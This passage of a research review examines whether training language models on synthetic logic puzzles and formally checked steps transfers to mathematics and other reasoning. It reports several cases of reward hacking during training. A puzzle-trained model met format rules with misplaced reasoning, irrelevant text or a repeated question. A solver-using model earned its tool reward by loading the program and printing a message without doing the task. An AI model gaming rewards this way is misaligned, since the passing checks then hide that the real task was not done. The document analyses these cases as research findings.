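A checker that accepts everything scores zero, because a is zero. Llama's F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. On math olympiad problems, however, F1 fell from 5.3 to 4.1 after the first 5,000 examples, then rose to 18.6 with the full dataset.

An F1 of 19.2 is too low for most practical uses. A checker would score about that if it accepted 80% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 11% of faulty ones. On the same benchmark, *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 67.5 for a process reward model that writes out its reasoning and was trained on synthetic judgements.

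The improvement may also come mostly from labelling more steps wrong, rather than from better logic. In Kamoi and colleagues' tests, the same untrained Llama had an AUC of 67.4%, so it already scored a correct step above an incorrect one about two times in three. Its F1 could still be close to zero if it almost never scored a step low enough to label it wrong. Training on data full of errors would make it label more steps wrong, which raises F1 even if its ranking of the steps stays the same. Reporting the AUC before and after training would show how much of the rise came from better judgement.

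Finding the first error is hard for much stronger models too. Chi and Wang tested several on 100 of their synthetic proofs, each seven to ten steps long. A model failed a proof if it flagged a correct step before the real error. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the proofs. For Google's Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94.1% and 82.5%.

### Checks written out in words

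The FoVer checker and Chi and Wang's checker judge a step immediately, without writing out their checks first. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Generative Verifiers* that a checker can handle longer problems than it was trained on if it writes out its checks before judging. They used two simple tasks, sorting a list of words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list.

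The checkers were versions of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and they judged whole answers. They were trained on lists of two to four words, then tested on lists of five words for the sorting task and six for the last-letter task. Gemma-2B also generated the answers to be checked, while a program wrote the example checks. For the proposed order "apple, courage, cell", the program first tests whether the answer has the same words as the original list. It then tests whether each pair of neighboring words is in alphabetical order. "Courage" and "cell" are not, so the final verdict is "No".

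When the checker chose among sampled answers, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, averaged over the two tasks. This was almost as good as choosing perfectly, so most of the remaining failures were problems for which Gemma-2B had produced no correct answer. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing any checks did only about as well as a standard reward model, so most of the checker's advantage over such a model came from the written checks.

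Checking a longer list requires more comparisons of the same kind. Going from four words to five adds one neighbouring pair, which the checker can treat exactly like the others. This probably explains why the method worked on longer lists, but it also limits what the result shows, because the task stayed the same. The datasets also weren't tiny, with about 50,000 training examples for last letters and 100,000 for sorting, because the researchers sampled many answers to each list.

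The same approach helped less on mathematics, where another language model wrote the training checks, some of which contained mistakes. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained checkers on grade-school problems and used them to choose among solutions to other mathematics questions. Checkers that wrote out their checks beat a standard reward model by 0.5 percentage points on elementary questions and by 3.5 on abstract algebra.

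### Checkers trained on mathematics

Checkers trained on mathematics transfer poorly to distant subjects, as the earlier results in psychology and history suggested. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same in law, where they used checkers to weight votes among sampled answers. Qwen's mathematics checker improved on an ordinary majority vote by 1.3%, while VersaPRM, trained on synthetic reasoning from many fields, improved on it by 7.9%.

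Kamoi and colleagues' results show a similar weakness. On the scheduling test, untrained Qwen chose a correct answer 91.2% of the time, while the three mathematics-trained checkers did so 82.0% to 86.4% of the time. However, one of the three, trained on labels from human annotators, did significantly better than untrained Qwen on academic subjects without mathematics (62.0% against 58.0%).

VersaPRM's labels come from a stronger language model, so they are less reliable than Z3's or Isabelle's. Its success in law suggests that a checker can gain more from training on the right subjects than from having perfect labels. Most legal arguments have no solver like Z3, so a developer who uses only formally verified labels has to rely on transfer from other subjects.

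The two kinds of data can also be combined. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes about a million reasoning steps generated from formal planning problems, in which a solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Adding these steps to widely used training sets for process reward models substantially improved results in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. This supports using formal puzzles to supplement other data, but it doesn't show what a checker would learn from them alone. A million steps is also far more than a small puzzle dataset provides.

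### What a mathematical guarantee would require

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's transfer with a theorem. It gives an upper limit on a checker's average error on new tasks:

error on new tasks ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + √[(KL + ln(4√m / δ)) / 2m] + 2R

The terms have the following meanings:

- Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong, which should be close to zero for Z3 and Isabelle.
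- D is the total variation distance between the training steps and the new ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one kind of step, so it ranges from 0 to 1.
- L measures how sharply the checker's score can change between similar steps.
- KL measures how far training moved the checker from a starting point fixed before anyone saw the data.
- m is the number of training steps, and R measures how easily this type of model can fit random labels.

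The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training data. It assumes that the training steps are independent samples and that the error for each step lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that steps with similar internal representations get similar labels, which is a strong assumption for logic because changing one symbol can make a valid step invalid.

For FoVer, D almost certainly makes the limit uninformative. Every training step is written in formal notation and almost no step in an English solution is, so D is close to 1. The limit is then at least about 1, and no checker can have an average error above 1 anyway. The theorem doesn't help explain why a checker trained on symbols should work on English, because a change in notation raises the limit as much as a change in reasoning would.

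Rahman and Alsharari don't measure D for the FoVer data. They tabulate the limit for values of D from 0.05 to 0.30, but the 0.252 they give for D = 0.30 can't be right, because the formula adds only non-negative terms to D. They also give no value for KL. With 40,000 training steps, the square root stays under 0.1 only if KL is below about 800, and a network with eight billion adjustable weights could easily exceed that. An informative guarantee would need a measure of distance that compares the inferences and ignores notation.

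## Training a solver by reward on a few thousand puzzles

Developers who train a solver with a rule-based reward don't need a checker that transfers, but the solver can still fail to generalise, because training maximises only

average reward = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is a puzzle from the generator, y is the policy's response and R is the reward. The average includes only puzzles that the generator produces, so two policies that respond identically to those puzzles earn the same reward, even if one fails on everything else. A shortcut that gives the right answers to those puzzles earns as much as valid deduction, because the program checks only the answer.

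Xie, Gao and colleagues found that a solver got better at competition mathematics after training on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, each with three to seven inhabitants. The solver was originally a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions.

### Scoring three responses by hand

For each response, the program adds a format reward of 1 or −1 to an answer reward of 2, −1.5 or −2. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, prints a three-person puzzle from the same task:

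- Michael says that Ethan is a knight if and only if Michael is a knight.
- Zoey says that Zoey is a knight or Ethan is a knight.
- Ethan says that Michael is a knave if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Michael is a knight, the statement Michael makes is true, so Ethan is a knight too. If Michael is a knave, the statement is false, so Ethan's role differs from Michael's and Ethan is again a knight. Zoey's statement is therefore true, so Zoey is a knight. Ethan's statement is also true, so Michael has the same role as Zoey, and all three are knights.

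| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the right place and answers that all three are knights | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reasons in the right place but answers that Michael is a knave and the others are knights | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Works out that all three are knights but leaves out the section for the final answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The last response contains a correct deduction but gets the lowest score. Getting two of the three roles right earns no more than getting none right.

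A model can gain a lot of reward from the format alone. If it uses the right format and guesses the roles, it solves one three-person puzzle in eight, and its average reward is

1 + (1/8 × 2) + (7/8 × −1.5) ≈ −0.06

This is almost three points higher than the −3 given for a response with no readable answer. The model has to solve more puzzles to gain the remaining three points.

Besides the tricks described earlier, the model got around the early rules by putting its reasoning in the answer section, adding irrelevant text, repeating the question instead of reasoning, or going back to reasoning after it had answered. The researchers then required each section marker to appear exactly once and in the right order, and put the marker that opens the reasoning into the prompt. They call the final rules "nearly unhackable", but the program still can't check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

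The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, compares each reward with the others in the same batch:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the three responses above formed a whole batch, their advantages would be about 1.3, −0.1 and −1.2. The update would make the first response more probable and the other two less probable.

### Larger puzzles and competition mathematics

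The table shows the percentage of new puzzles that the model solved before and after training. The training data did not include two-person or eight-person puzzles.

| Inhabitants | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| After | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 | 89 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points from six inhabitants to seven and by 13 from seven to eight, so there was no sudden drop at the edge of the training range. On eight-person puzzles, the trained model did much better than OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o (11%) and o1 (20%), but worse than DeepSeek R1 (83%).

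The mathematics results are less impressive in absolute terms. Xie, Gao and colleagues report relative gains of 125% on AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, and 38% on the easier AMC. In their charts, the model starts with 4 correct answers on AIME questions from 2021 to 2024 and 29 on AMC questions from 2022 and 2023, so these gains bring it to about 9 and 40 after 1,500 training steps.

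The researchers don't state how many questions they used. AIME has two 15-question papers a year, so the full set for four years would have 120 questions, and accuracy would have risen from about 3% to 7.5%. If the AMC set was the four AMC 12 papers from those two years, it would have 100 questions, and accuracy would have risen from 29% to 40%.

Luck could explain some of the AIME gain. The gain was only five questions, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 questions if the two counts were independent. Scores at other points in training ranged from 3 to 10. The AMC gain makes luck alone a less likely explanation, but some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from practising the response format. The researchers report no control model that practised the format without learning logic.

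The model's responses also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps. Xie, Gao and colleagues doubt that length itself caused the improvement. In two other training runs, one model improved while its responses became slightly shorter, and the other wrote longer and longer responses without improving. Signs of checking and revising appeared within ten steps and gradually became more common.

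### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Xie, Gao and colleagues conclude from the memorisation scores compared earlier that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Their fine-tuned model imitated only the shortest correct answers that the original model wrote.

However, the two models learned from different answers as well as by different methods. The original model solved 40% of three-person puzzles but only 2% of seven-person ones, so its correct answers probably came mostly from small puzzles. Keeping the shortest answers also favoured brief reasoning, while reinforcement learning let responses grow to four times their original length. A fairer test would fine-tune the original model on the long, correct answers that the reinforcement-learning model wrote late in training.

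Fine-tuning can work better than this comparison suggests. It did for GPT-4o-mini on eight-person puzzles, although that is a different model and had trained on puzzles of that size. Xie, Gao and colleagues compared the two methods only on Knights and Knaves and don't report AIME or AMC scores for the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show which method transfers better to mathematics.

### Theory of mind

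Training with a similar method did not transfer when the questions tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, even when they are wrong. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model in the Knights and Knaves experiment. They used the same algorithm with a simpler reward of 0.1 for the right format and 1 for a correct answer.

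The researchers took 900 training questions from each of three datasets. HiToM has stories, written from templates, in which people move objects between rooms. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss information. ExploreToM has stories generated by a program to be difficult for language models. The researchers trained seven models, one for every combination of the three datasets.

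The table below includes two tests that no model was trained on. OpenToM is a separate set of stories about beliefs. The FANToM list questions use the same kind of conversation as the training data but ask for a list of people, such as everyone who knows a certain fact. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the untrained model was told to reason step by step.

| Training data | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
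|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on and hardly at all on the others. All seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. With about 600 questions, the standard error of each score is around two points, so none of them was clearly better than the untrained model. Over ten passes through the data, accuracy on the training benchmarks kept rising while accuracy on the held-out ones stayed flat, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

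Without the instruction to reason step by step, the untrained model scored 29.6% on the list questions. Against that baseline, the HiToM-trained model's 45.8% would be a gain of 16 points, but adding the instruction to the untrained model's prompt achieved most of that gain.

The FANToM results also show that a large gain can mean little. The training questions have two possible answers, so the untrained model's score of 27% suggests that it was consistently choosing the wrong one. It could have improved steeply by learning to prefer the other answer, without understanding much about what each person knew. The model that scored 91.5% on these questions did slightly worse than the untrained one at listing the people who knew a given fact.

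Sarangi and Salam found further signs of a shortcut in HiToM. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks an object is, a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is, and so on. The untrained model scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, its scores rose with each order, from 73.3% to 77.5% to 86.7%, and reached 94.2% on the fourth, which it had never seen. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered the first-order score to 35.0%.

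Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited regularities in the story templates that predict the answer better for higher-order questions. They did not identify these regularities, but it's hard to see why real reasoning about beliefs would work best on the most complicated questions. In the Knights and Knaves experiment, accuracy fell on larger puzzles, as one would expect from a solver that reasons. This makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule one out.

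### Training on many kinds of puzzle

A larger collection of puzzles might make narrow shortcuts less useful. In *SynLogic* (2025), Liu, Fan and colleagues assembled 35 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and scheduling, and provided a checking program for each. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 33,000 puzzles and a seven-billion-parameter model on 16,000 easier ones. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), Wong, Deng and colleagues used seven kinds of puzzle and also rewarded correct intermediate steps. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel trained a nine-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle and taught it to find the answers using programs such as Z3.

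The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Training puzzles | New puzzles of the same kinds | Other puzzle tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 kinds, 7B model | 2.8 → 44.4 | 11.6 → 48.1 | 31.6 → 45.6 |
| 35 kinds, 32B model | 1.6 → 52.9 | 10.9 → 62.2 | 39.4 → 53.0 |
| Seven kinds | near-perfect after training | none reported | 44.5 → 48.2 |
| One kind, with solving programs | 14.1 → 97.2 | 33.9 → 59.9 | 86.7 → 88.3 |

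The mathematics scores in the first two rows are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH 500. Those in the third row are averages over seven tests, and those in the last row are for AIME 2025.

The smaller *SynLogic* model trained on 27 kinds of puzzle because it never solved a puzzle of the other eight kinds. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same puzzle. If all of them fail, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Liu, Fan and colleagues therefore set the difficulty separately for each kind of puzzle. At the hardest setting, DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini still had to solve some puzzles within ten attempts.

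The gains in mathematics are large, but these models started from versions of Qwen2.5 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's instruction-following versions, which had no *SynLogic* training, also did well on the same tests. The smaller puzzle-trained model averaged 45.6%, about the same as Alibaba's 45.1%, and the larger one averaged 53.0%, somewhat above Alibaba's 49.9%. Some of the gain probably came from learning to complete an answer in the required form.

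KOR-Bench, the other puzzle test in these two rows, is also closer to the training data than readers might assume from its separate column. Liu, Fan and colleagues took many of their puzzle types from existing benchmarks, including KOR-Bench. They confirmed that no test item appeared in the training data, but the kinds of puzzle overlap.

Their most informative experiment compared two 32-billion-parameter models. One trained on 35,000 mathematics problems and 9,000 programming problems, and the other on the same problems plus 17,000 puzzles. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the second spent less of its training on mathematics and programming.

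| Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (difficult reasoning puzzles) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Both models were trained to answer in the right format, so format can't explain the differences. Adding puzzles raised scores by 6 to 10 points on tests that resemble them and by 1 to 2 points on the rest. The smaller gains could be noise, especially on AIME, which has 30 questions, but the puzzles did not visibly lower scores in the other subjects.

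Wong and colleagues tested whether training on several kinds of puzzle works better than training on one. Models trained on a single kind averaged between 44.0% and 46.8% on the seven mathematics tests, compared with 44.5% before training. Nonograms, in which the solver fills in a grid from clues about each row and column, helped the most. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses and other attributes, lowered the average slightly. Knights and Knaves raised it to 45.8%, but the AMC score did not change. Training on all seven kinds gave the highest average, 48.2%.

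That average gives every test equal weight, which makes the improvement look broader than it was. The model trained on all seven kinds correctly answered two more AIME questions, three more AMC questions and about 13 more questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. These are the three smallest tests, with 30, 40 and apparently 91 questions. Its average over the other four fell by 0.7 points. If every question counted equally, accuracy would have risen from about 65.7% to 66.3%.

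### Letting a program do the search

A language model that can call a solving program only has to describe the puzzle correctly. Suppose a factory packs exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and six, and the puzzle asks how many combinations of boxes are possible. The model can write 4x + 6y = 50, where x and y are the numbers of each kind of box, and call the program to find every solution. There are four: (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1). The program also does the extra search that larger puzzles need.

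Sun and Meel first fine-tuned their model on 1,260 worked examples of 16 types of problem. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench, each of which asks whether a list of conditions can all be true together. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 + ε, where ε is small. Guessing between yes and no earns an average of −ε/2, so admitting uncertainty is better than guessing.

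The model also earns 0.1 points for the answer format, 0.1 for running the solving program named in the prompt without errors, and 1 point if its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. The formula reward covers part of the reasoning that a check on the final answer would miss. When the researchers removed it, the model sometimes earned the reward for running the program by loading it and printing a message, without describing the puzzle.

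Even this check doesn't guarantee a complete translation. In one published example, the model left out the first of four conditions and still received full marks, because the other three imply it.

The rise from 14.1% to 97.2% on SAT-Bench overstates the improvement in reasoning, because fewer than 20% of the untrained model's responses contained a readable answer. A guess would be right half the time. Unreadable answers may also have lowered the untrained model's score on Enigmata, the separate puzzle collection. A better comparison is with a model that learned to run code on the same SAT-Bench puzzles without the worked examples or the reward for correct formulas. It scored 83.5% on SAT-Bench and 47.9% on Enigmata, while the *SAT-RL* model scored 97.2% and 59.9%. The worked examples included Sudoku and magic squares, which also appear in Enigmata but make up only about 9% of its 1,901 items.

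Tool variety mattered more for transfer than for accuracy on the training task. During normal training, each prompt named one of five solving programs at random. Without this randomization, the model used Z3 for over 99% of its calls. Its SAT-Bench accuracy barely changed, at 97.0%, but its Enigmata accuracy was 52.7% instead of 59.9%.

The effect on mathematics was much smaller. Over eight attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, correct answers rose from 208 to 212 out of 240. The original and trained models each solved 28 of the 30 questions at least once.

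## What decides whether puzzle training transfers

Training a solver on Knights and Knaves puzzles improved its performance at competition mathematics, but training on stories about people's beliefs did not help with other stories of the same kind. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference, and more than one may be true. Some imply that part of the reported transfer isn't real.

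### Skills from pretraining

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already produces sometimes. Puzzle training might therefore help with mathematics mainly by making the model use skills from pretraining more reliably.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a lopsided pattern that fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 examples from one field at a time. The table shows its accuracy in percent at the start and end of training.

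| Training data | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Knights and Knaves | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Enigmata puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

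Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics barely improved the Knights and Knaves score. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few puzzles in pretraining. The model trained on Knights and Knaves also rose from 8.1% to 21.5% on GPQA, but guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model probably learned to give readable answers rather than learning science.

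*Model-Task Alignment Drives Distinct RL Outcomes* (2025) tests the explanation by changing the reward. It measures how familiar a task is by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on *SynLogic* puzzles with either correct or random rewards. The table shows its accuracy in percent on new *SynLogic* puzzles and on the five parts of KOR-Bench.

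| Test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynLogic* | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Operations | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Counterfactuals | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 |
| Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 |
| Ciphers | 4.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| Puzzles | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 |

The model already had a high pass@k on two parts of KOR-Bench, operations and counterfactuals. These parts improved the most with correct rewards, and only they improved much with random rewards. On operations, random rewards produced almost half the gain that correct rewards did. Correct rewards also helped with unfamiliar tasks, so a model can still learn those, but familiarity affects how much it gains and how accurate the reward must be.

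A model's current accuracy can be a poor guide to what it could learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of the same OLMo model from different points in its original training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one version's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%.

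### A limit on what rewards can add

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derived a limit on what it can achieve. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and that training subtracts the KL penalty described at the start of this report. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability Q, the best possible policy does so with probability

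P = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

With β = 0.2, *a* is about 148. A 1% chance of a correct answer can then rise to 60%, but a one-in-a-million chance can rise only to about 0.015%, and a zero chance stays at zero.

The formula applies to each training question separately. It doesn't describe how training on a puzzle changes the answer to a mathematics question. That depends on how the network shares what it learns between the two. Some developers also leave out the penalty, and without it there is no limit for any answer that the original model has some chance of giving.

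Ni and colleagues ran experiments that are more relevant to transfer. They trained small networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had seen. The networks had to transform strings of characters. One operation replaces every character according to a fixed map, for example turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT, and another moves the first character to the end.

Networks pretrained on problems with only one or two replacement steps solved no three-step problems, even after GRPO. When three-step problems made up a third of the pretraining data, GRPO raised accuracy on them by 39 percentage points. Similarly, networks pretrained on the two operations only separately scored zero on problems that combined them. When 2.5% of the pretraining data combined the operations, accuracy was 75% before GRPO, and GRPO then raised it by up to 10 percentage points.

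GRPO did teach one task that was absent from pretraining. Networks pretrained only on two-step and three-step problems failed every one-step problem, but GRPO on one-step problems then raised their accuracy by 6 points. Every longer problem includes single steps, so pretraining had already covered most of what the task required. These networks had only about 45 million parameters, and it's much harder to tell what is new to a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

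### Practice and imitation

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model a method that it doesn't learn by copying finished solutions, such as finding one fact and using it to look up the next. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about fictional worlds. In a typical question, the model must name the nephew of a friend of whoever likes birdwatching, and the prompt includes an article about each of the 25 people in that fictional world. Other training sets contained arithmetic word problems, family trees, or Knights and Knaves puzzles.

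Reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions from any of these sets improved results on real questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% in relative terms after training on the fictional worlds. Those worlds contain no real facts, so it couldn't have learned the real answers from them. Training on real questions worked better.

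A program had also written step-by-step solutions to the arithmetic problems, so Kabra and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning with SFT. HotpotQA, the real-world test in the table, is a set of questions that each require two facts to answer. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
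| Qwen3-0.6B | New arithmetic problems | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | New arithmetic problems | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

The smaller model learned arithmetic better from SFT but improved more on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the synthetic task. The larger model's result is weaker than it looks, because a control that rewarded only the answer format raised its HotpotQA score to about 64. The same control raised the smaller model's score only to about 38, so format explains little of that model's gain.

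Marchiafava, Sen and Moua (2025), in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, also found that imitation did not transfer. They fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on 10,000 proofs by contradiction that a program had translated into English. For example, "b or c" can be proved from b by assuming that "b or c" is false, which would make b false and contradict the premise.

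| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.1 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| Predicting what programs do (CRUXEval) | 37.9 | 36.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Zebra puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The larger model did slightly worse on every test, and the smaller one lost almost half its accuracy on school mathematics. Marchiafava and colleagues don't report how well the models wrote new proofs, so the models may not even have learned the training task.

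In both experiments, the models copied text that a program had generated from templates. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own reasoning instead, so the source of the text may matter as much as the training method. Hou, Zhang and colleagues found that SFT can match reinforcement learning when both use the same sampled answers, which supports this idea.

### Reasoning moves that carry over

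Imitation did transfer when the solutions came from a strong reasoning model. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. One version added a small bonus to the reward for correct solutions that the fine-tuned model would have given low probability.

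The main test, OlymMATH-Hard, has 100 difficult mathematics problems, and the model attempted each one 32 times. In the table, "single" is the percentage of all attempts that were correct, and pass@32 is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, single | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, single | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
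| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Single-answer accuracy doesn't show whether a model solves more problems or solves the same ones more often. On OlymMATH-Hard, correct attempts rose from about 48 to 102 out of 3,200. Pass@32 rose from 16% to 36%, which means the model solved 20 more problems at least once.

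The original model might still have solved some of those problems with more attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^32

This is 28% for p = 1% and 62% for p = 3%, so a modest improvement in reliability can look like a new ability.

To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the written reasoning into short passages. Several language models sorted a sample of these into nine types, such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. The researchers then trained a small classifier to sort the passages in tens of thousands of solutions, counted how often each type appeared, and recorded the order in which the types came.

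On the mathematics problems, the original model almost never checked its work, proposed a hypothesis or backtracked. After supervised fine-tuning on puzzles, it averaged 4.0 checks, 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 backtracks per solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the average length of the longest run of setting up, calculating and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus fully restored backtracking and partly restored hypotheses.

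The change in style is clear, but it may not have caused the extra correct answers. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and the ordinary version solved 9 that the bonus version missed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. On the 16 problems, only 3 of the 24 successful attempts contained one of the sequences of hypotheses and backtracking the researchers were looking for. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

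Some of the benefit may also come from the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason about much more than puzzles. Most of the improvement on AIME 2025 came from imitating its solutions. The imitation also lengthened the reasoning from about 3 passages per mathematics solution to 20. Making the original model write equally long answers would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the moves.

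### Leaked test questions

If a model saw the test questions in pretraining, a higher score may reflect better recall. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
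| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of incomplete MATH-500 problems. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5 was released, so its problems could not have leaked into the training data.

These leaks could undermine the main mathematics results for puzzle training. Xie, Gao and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 on AMC and AIME exams from before 2025. The *SynLogic* models were also versions of Qwen2.5, and the table lists all three tests in their mathematics average as leaked. Yang and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models.

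Leaked test questions don't produce a gain by themselves, because the model had already seen them before puzzle training. Puzzle training would also have to make the memorised answers easier to retrieve. Experiments with random rewards suggest that this can happen.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained with correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the spurious rewards.

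Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely. In Qwen, this favoured reasoning by writing out code, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

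Wu and colleagues think the likely tokens were often memorised answers. They trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

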